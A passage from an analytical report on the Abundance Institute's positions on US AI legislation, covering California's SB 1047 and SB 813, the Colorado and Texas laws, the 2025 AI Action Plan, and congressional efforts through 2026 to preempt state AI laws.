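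Chilson also compared the bill to an FTC consent order imposed on an entire industry before anyone had broken the law. The comparison is accurate about the paperwork, but any rule set in advance applies to companies that have done nothing wrong. He predicted that the bill would delay the largest models by three to six months and cost tens of millions of dollars, but he did not show how he reached either figure.

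Wiener told critics that the bill would require the largest developers to do safety testing they had already promised to do. The AI company Anthropic, after winning several amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Kohler and Klaus (2024) observed in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the dispute divided people who work on AI.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings. The law review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) also lists regulatory fragmentation and the need for federal coordination among his concerns. These reasons overlap with the institute's, but OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed the bill, and each had more influence in California than a new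 think tank from Utah. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In a statement published by the Governor of California (2025), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes said the law moved towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report on AI policy.

### Colorado and Texas

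Unlike SB 1047, Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). High-risk systems are those that play a substantial part in decisions such as hiring or lending. The Act regulated uses, as Chilson recommends, and put duties on deployers as well as developers. The institute still criticised it. In *Comment on Request for Information*, Chilson and Smith (2025) called it a law "that no one knows how to implement".

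That was an exaggeration, but Colorado's own officials had serious doubts. Governor Jared Polis set out his reservations in a letter when he signed the Act, and legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. By July 2026 the state was preparing rules under a newer law, SB 26-189. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups warned, by contrast, that the new law's wording might create "corporate-friendly loopholes". Supporters of such laws argue that a right to sue for discrimination does little good without a duty to disclose, because a rejected applicant often has no way of knowing that software was involved.

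In January 2025 Koopman published an article in the Houston Chronicle asking whether Texas could strangle its AI boom before it started. He was apparently criticizing a bill by Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, that resembled Colorado's law. The newsletter article *Texas Plows Ahead* described the bill's proposed regulator as far more powerful than the one in SB 1047. Texas legislators abandoned most of that bill and passed a narrower one that June. It mainly prohibits certain intentional abuses of AI and creates a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under relaxed rules. Koopman was one of many critics, so the outcome is weak evidence of his own influence.

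### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI plan, and Chilson and his colleague Josh Smith submitted the institute's comment on March 14. They asked the White House to discourage restrictive state laws, set up a federal sandbox and speed up energy projects. They also wanted the Justice Department to support lawsuits arguing that particular state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce.

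Chilson took some of this advice to a House Oversight subcommittee on April 1. According to the House Oversight Committee's *America's AI Moonshot* (2025), he told members that states had introduced over 900 AI bills since January. Most state bills never pass, so that count reflects legislative activity more than the rules companies actually face. He also said that Texas had added almost twice as much generating capacity as other grids. The institute's comment gives 25 gigawatts for Texas and 15 for the next-fastest grid, or about two-thirds more for Texas.

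Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, accepted that AI had great benefits but rejected a choice between innovation and safeguards, saying "the health, safety, and privacy of our people are not barriers". Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen disputed the energy argument. He said forecasters had overestimated electricity demand during the early internet boom, and warned that customers could end up paying for power plants nobody needed.

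The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan matched parts of the institute's comment but left out several of its boldest proposals.

| Subject | Institute's comment, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Advise states when their AI rules would make them ineligible for federal funds | Consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds |
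| Sandboxes | One sandbox shared by federal agencies | Sandboxes or "centers of excellence" for testing AI |
| AI Safety Institute | Rename it and absorb it into the wider standards agency | Use the renamed body to evaluate advanced models for security risks |
| Environmental review | New exemptions, mainly for energy projects | New exemptions for data centres |
| Developers' liability | Limit it when third parties misuse a model | No such limit |
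| Right to compute | A federal law | No such law |

The plan most closely matches the institute's suggestions on funding for states, though it also said the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws. Its other main proposal on state rules, which the institute had not suggested, was for the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether those rules interfered with the commission's work. TechFreedom (2025), another think tank with Stand Together funding, later sent the White House comments on the limits of the commission's authority over AI.

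None of this shows that the institute influenced the plan. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, and large AI companies were also asking for relief from state laws. The institute's comment drew on a paper from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz about dividing AI policy between Congress and the states. The administration had already promised to remove barriers to AI and would probably have reached several of these ideas without help.

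### Laws the institute has praised

The institute's favourite state law is Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024. At the April hearing, Chilson praised it for extending ordinary consumer protection to AI and creating a regulatory sandbox, whose first participant was ElizaChat, the mental health app for teenagers. The Act also requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. Chilson's support for the Act is compatible with his earlier opposition to compulsory labels in political advertising, because the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than commercial speech.

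In the Action Plan comment, Chilson and Smith also praised New York's law on deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) because it penalises people who make and distribute harmful content rather than the developers of image-generating models.

Their model for a "right to compute" was Montana's SB 212, which became law in April 2025. Such a law lets government restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. American courts apply a similarly demanding test to laws that discriminate by race, and few laws survive it. The state would have to prove its case before acting, which is difficult when the danger comes from technology that doesn't exist yet. SB 212 also contained a safety provision for AI that controls critical infrastructure, so even the institute's model law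 included some advance regulation.

Barkley spoke to a Montana legislative committee that November. In his slides, *AI: What's at Stake* (2025), he said the main mission of technology policy was to put everything on "the TV price curve", a reference to the steep fall in television prices.

### Three more California bills

CalMatters' *Abundance Institute*, a page in the news organisation's database of California politics, lists the institute as "Against" three bills from the 2025–26 session. It gives no dates or reasons. Two of the bills changed a great deal, so the page does not show which versions of them the institute opposed.

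SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill titled "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (Plural Policy, *SB 813*, 2025). These private bodies would certify AI developers' safety practices. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients that certification might give a developer a defence in court. Chilson asked Congress for a similar protection, a federal safe harbour, in April 2025. If the institute opposed the early version of SB 813, it may have disliked each state creating its own certifiers, or doubted that certification would stay voluntary.

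According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the 2026 version of SB 813 called for a state agency to designate independent AI auditors with demonstrated expertise. These auditors could check a system against state law or an advanced safety standard. The bill's sponsor was Fathom (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026), a nonprofit that publicly argues that independent experts can update standards faster than legislators can. SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

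AB 1018 would have required developers to test systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Deployers would have had to tell people when a system was helping to decide their case and let them appeal. The bill passed the Assembly in 2025 but stalled in the Senate that September and was carried over into 2026. Like Colorado's law, it regulated uses of AI, so the institute must oppose it for some reason other than a dislike of regulating models.

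The institute almost certainly opposed the original version of SB 420, Senator Steve Padilla's 2025 California bill on high-risk automated decision systems. That version would have required developers and deployers to assess their systems for discrimination. The database now lists SB 420 as a bill on property tax and detention facilities, which a technology think tank is unlikely to be concerned with, but California legislators can replace a bill's entire text while keeping its number.

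## The push for Congress to override state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans tried to bar states from enforcing nearly all of their AI laws for ten years. They put the moratorium in the budget package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but the Senate removed it. President Trump has since pursued part of the same goal by executive order, and Chilson has twice joined Americans for Prosperity in asking Congress to try again.

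### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the package on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. Its moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, though states could still have imposed criminal penalties. The ban applied to laws specifically about AI, including city and county laws, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. It would have left ordinary fraud statutes in force but blocked Colorado's AI Act and probably the disclosure requirement in Utah's AI law, which Chilson had praised a few weeks earlier.

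The Senate was using a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to budget matters, so its Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to federal funding. States that regulated AI models could have lost their share of $500 million in new money for AI infrastructure, but a state willing to give up that money could have kept its laws.

Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes a late compromise in which two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. The exemption covered "generally applicable" laws, including those on child online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, warned that this wording would cause litigation and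 might not save the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. Chilson disagreed, arguing that the broader exemption made those laws more likely to survive. The exemption named their subjects, which supports him, but a law written to stop AI from imitating singers burdens AI more than anything else, and a court could have called that disproportionate.

Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on July 1, according to Inside Privacy, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since even Cruz voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. Chilson told Reason that the result was disappointing but not surprising, and that Congress still had to establish a federal framework.

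State officials had campaigned against the moratorium. MacKenzie reported in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* that 260 legislators from all 50 states signed a letter opposing it, a month after 40 state attorneys general had done the same.

### The December 2025 executive order

Supporters next considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill. S&P Global (2025) reported on December 2 that Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce backed a moratorium, through either that bill or an executive order. The defence bill passed without a moratorium, and Trump signed the order on December 11.

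A president cannot override a state law by executive order. Before Trump signed the order, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told S&P Global that "only Congress can actually enact" a single national standard. The order therefore directed federal agencies to use powers they already had, such as bringing lawsuits and setting conditions on grants. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, Jung (2026) found that the Justice Department was the only agency to meet the March 11 deadline.

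| Agency | Instruction | Progress by June 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Task force began on January 9 and joined a case against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department | Publish an evaluation of "onerous" state AI laws | No evaluation |
| Commerce Department | Announce that states with such laws cannot receive certain broadband funds | No announcement |
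| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override state rules | Waiting for Commerce's evaluation |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain how far federal law on deception overrides state AI laws | No statement |

Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9 to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court order followed. Jung counts this as the task force's first win, but because Colorado quickly backed down and later replaced the law, the case didn't show how the government's arguments would fare against a state that fought back.

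The interstate-commerce lawsuits the institute recommended in its Action Plan comment face a serious obstacle. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A state that treats local and outside AI developers alike could rely on that precedent.

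The order also called for a legislative proposal to Congress. According to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*, the proposal was not supposed to override state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or states' own purchases of AI.

### What the coalition asked for

On January 28, 2026, representatives of 43 organisations sent Congress a more modest request than the ten-year moratorium. Americans for Prosperity published the letter as *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The group's chief government affairs officer, Brent Gardner, signed first, and Chilson signed for the Abundance Institute. Two more signatories, Concerned Veterans for America and the LIBRE Initiative, belong to the Koch network. Free-market think tanks also signed, as did trade associations such as NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA),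 whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

The signatories supported a "targeted" approach that would preempt "certain state laws and regulations specific to artificial intelligence". Under this wording, Congress would override only some state AI laws, and existing statutes on fraud or discrimination would continue to apply because they are not specific to AI. The signatories did not name any state laws or give a test for choosing which ones to preempt.

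The first limit is also less clear than it looks. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found very little agreement among experts about which laws count as generally applicable. If a state amended its ordinary civil rights law to say that it covers hiring software, one lawyer could call the amended law general while another called the amendment an AI law.

The signatories used "temporary" to mean a limited period in which Congress would write a lasting national framework, but they didn't say how many years. A deadline would put some pressure on Congress to act, but Congress could extend it. In 1998 it barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

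The House moratorium had a fixed term and covered every AI-specific law outside its exemptions. The letter's wording could fit either a one-year pause on a few safety laws or something close to the moratorium, which probably made it easier for 43 organisations to sign.

Their main argument was that a few large states could set rules for the whole country, since companies rarely build a separate product for each state. They also raised concerns about startups' compliance costs, though the safety laws in California and New York are aimed at the largest developers, who would also gain from preemption.

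The White House published a four-page legislative framework that March, and on March 24 a similar coalition wrote to Congress in support. Gardner and Chilson again signed first and second. The signatories did not describe preemption as temporary in this letter, which was published by Independent Women (2026), a conservative advocacy group. They asked for "a consistent national standard" but accepted that states have an important role in enforcing laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

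In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026) compared the framework to the term sheet in a business deal, a short list of what one side wants. He rejected the charge that preemption would give AI companies immunity. General tort law would still apply, he wrote, and Congress would override only new state duties and new grounds for suing developers over harms that other people cause. That is narrower than immunity, but a victim would need those new grounds if general tort law did not cover the developer. A year earlier he had asked Congress to limit developers' liability for misuse by third parties, and preemption would achieve part of that. He also cited the coalition's letter as evidence of support without mentioning that he had signed it.

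### Americans for Prosperity and Koch's energy business

In March 2025, Americans for Prosperity analysts Faith Burns and James Czerniawski sent comments to the federal office preparing the AI Action Plan. They wrote that the more than 800 state proposals to regulate AI were "couched in fear of the technology", and that the government should "clear the red tape" holding back energy companies that wanted to power data centres. Americans for Prosperity wrote again in May, to a working group on AI and energy. Czerniawski later moved to the Consumer Choice Center and signed both coalition letters on its behalf.

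DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, published in December 2025, quoted these comments and argued that the policy could make money for Koch's companies. Koch, Inc. owns refineries, pipelines and natural gas businesses, and data centres need a lot of electricity. Koch's real estate arm has also begun building data centres. Americans for Prosperity spent $20 million campaigning for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut clean energy tax credits and contained the moratorium until the Senate vote.

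DeSmog shows that Koch has a financial interest in the growth of AI, but cites no document showing that this interest led to the network's AI policy, which fits the network's older views on regulation. The article's best evidence about motive is the campaign against clean energy credits. The article reports that solar and wind make up nearly 80 percent of planned electricity projects, so a group that cared only about powering AI quickly would have had reason to keep the credits, while a group opposed to subsidies in general would not.

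The DeSmog article also notes that Dean Ball, who helped draft the Action Plan, had worked at the Mercatus Center, which has received millions of dollars from a Koch foundation. That past job does not show that the Koch network directed his work in government. The article does not discuss the Abundance Institute, and the energy argument is weaker for the institute because it is a nonprofit with no pipelines or refineries.

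### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill, and eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to the Institute for Law & AI (2026), Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had influenced her decision. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invited experts and the public to comment before the bill's formal introduction.

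For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI and how companies deploy or offer it. In exchange, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Developers that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million a day. Auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check the developers' work.

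The table shows how three proposals would affect the main kinds of state AI law. The entries for the January letter are inferences from its general wording.

| Kind of state law | House moratorium, May 2025 | Coalition letter, January 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for frontier models | Overridden | Probably overridden | Overridden for three years, with federal duties instead |
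| Automated decisions about jobs or housing | Overridden | Possibly overridden | Mostly kept |
| Chatbots and children | Overridden, apart from criminal penalties | Unclear | Mostly kept |

Frontier-model laws govern the most advanced general-purpose systems, and all three proposals are likely to affect them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" such laws in California, New York and Illinois, and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that the Illinois law would stand, but Trahan's office is the better source on her own draft. The Examiner also noted that the federal government could take over a state's lawsuit at any time. Trahan's office said the draft would also override California's law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and part of another on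 watermarks.

Most duties in automated-decision laws fall on the employer or lender using the software, and the draft preserves those duties. It might override a requirement that developers test for bias while building a model. States could still require chatbot companies to verify users' ages or respond to talk of suicide, since those are conditions on offering the product, but the draft might also override rules on how to train the underlying model.

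The Abundance Institute does not appear to have published a position on the draft, and its record suggests reasons both to support and to oppose it. The draft would create the national standard for model development that Chilson wants. It would also impose advance duties much like those he opposed in California's SB 1047, and leave states free to pass the kind of automated-decision laws the institute has opposed. Patrick Hedger, policy director of NetChoice, which signed both coalition letters, applauded the federal standard but told the Examiner that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk.

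Opponents came from both parties. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". A group of House Democrats declined to support the text on the day of its release, in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said it would turn the minimum protection states now provide into a federal maximum. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state lawmakers feared losing their powers again. Anthropic wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favour.

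### Evidence about the patchwork

Supporters of preemption often call state AI laws a "patchwork" and cite the number of bills introduced. *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026), an April memo from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, examined the AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. The group's summary, *New IFS Report on State AI Laws* (2026), cited a count of 136 bills enacted out of 1,136 in 2025, about 12 percent, and argued that the administration had misdescribed what states were doing. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) looked only at bills that could affect private companies' AI work and found that states had enacted 20 of 210.

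Counting enacted laws is better than counting bills, but neither count shows whether the laws conflict. Two contradictory laws could force a company out of a state, even if a hundred similar ones would be easy to follow. Chilson wrote that a patchwork would make it impossible to build products that comply with 50 different regimes at once, but neither he nor the January signatories identified two enacted laws that a company cannot obey together. Without such an example, the more likely problem is the expense of tracking many laws and meeting the strictest, which can still be heavy for a small firm.

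Two business groups have tried to estimate the dollar value of overriding state AI laws. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimated that the federal government would gain about $600 billion over ten years. About $39 billion would come from cheaper contractors, assuming that uniform rules would increase their use of AI by a fifth. The other $561 billion would be tax revenue from faster economic growth. To get that figure, CCIA took a forecast that AI would raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035, added up the extra output for each year, and multiplied the total of about $3.2 trillion by the usual federal tax share of 17.3 percent.

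This attributes all the growth expected from AI to preemption, which assumes AI would add nothing to the economy while states could regulate it. CCIA itself claims only that state laws would delay "most" of the benefit. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the growth, the tax gain would be about $56 billion.

The Chamber of Commerce's estimate measures the cost of strict rules, not the cost of a patchwork of state laws. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) reported that applying Colorado's AI Act nationwide could mean the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030, based on a forecast that the Act would reduce productivity in Colorado by 1 percent. If every state had Colorado's rules, there would be no patchwork, and a federal law with the same content would cost just as much. The estimate is therefore evidence for lighter rules at both the state and federal level.

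State lawmakers reply that they have acted because Congress has not. In December 2025 the leaders of the National Conference of State Legislatures said preemption would "undermine the democratic process". One of them, Barry Usher, was majority whip of the Montana Senate, which had passed the "right to compute" law that the institute admires. In 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). These laws could create 14 sets of requirements, but they also show that both parties want rules on the subject.

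In a September 2025 study of preemption, the Carnegie Endowment drew on the regulation of earlier technologies. Car regulation is one example of a compromise. Since 1967, federal law has generally barred states from setting their own emissions standards for new vehicles, but California can apply for permission to set stricter ones, which other states may then copy. Manufacturers face at most two sets of standards at a time, and California can test a stricter rule before Congress or a federal agency considers it. A similar arrangement for AI would address much of the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, though it would not satisfy people whose real objection is to California's rules.

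### The position in December 2026

Congress does not appear to have passed any general preemption of state AI laws by early December 2026. Pending bills will lapse when the Congress elected in November takes office on January 3, 2027, so supporters of the Obernolte–Trahan proposal will probably have to start again.

The White House has meanwhile turned to voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The accord cannot override state law. But if the audits work, supporters of preemption could argue that state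 safety laws are redundant, and opponents could answer that companies can abandon a voluntary promise.

Chilson's most recent known testimony to Congress was on June 30, at a House hearing on economic competitiveness. Chilson (2026) cited sources on European technology rules, Chinese open-weight models, a draft Open-Source AI Leadership Act and other subjects, but did not cite the Great American AI Act. He also cited an essay that he and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had published two weeks earlier, *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI?" Whatever Just Happened to Anthropic*. Judging by the title, they thought that what had happened to Anthropic was worse than a federal licensing agency for AI.
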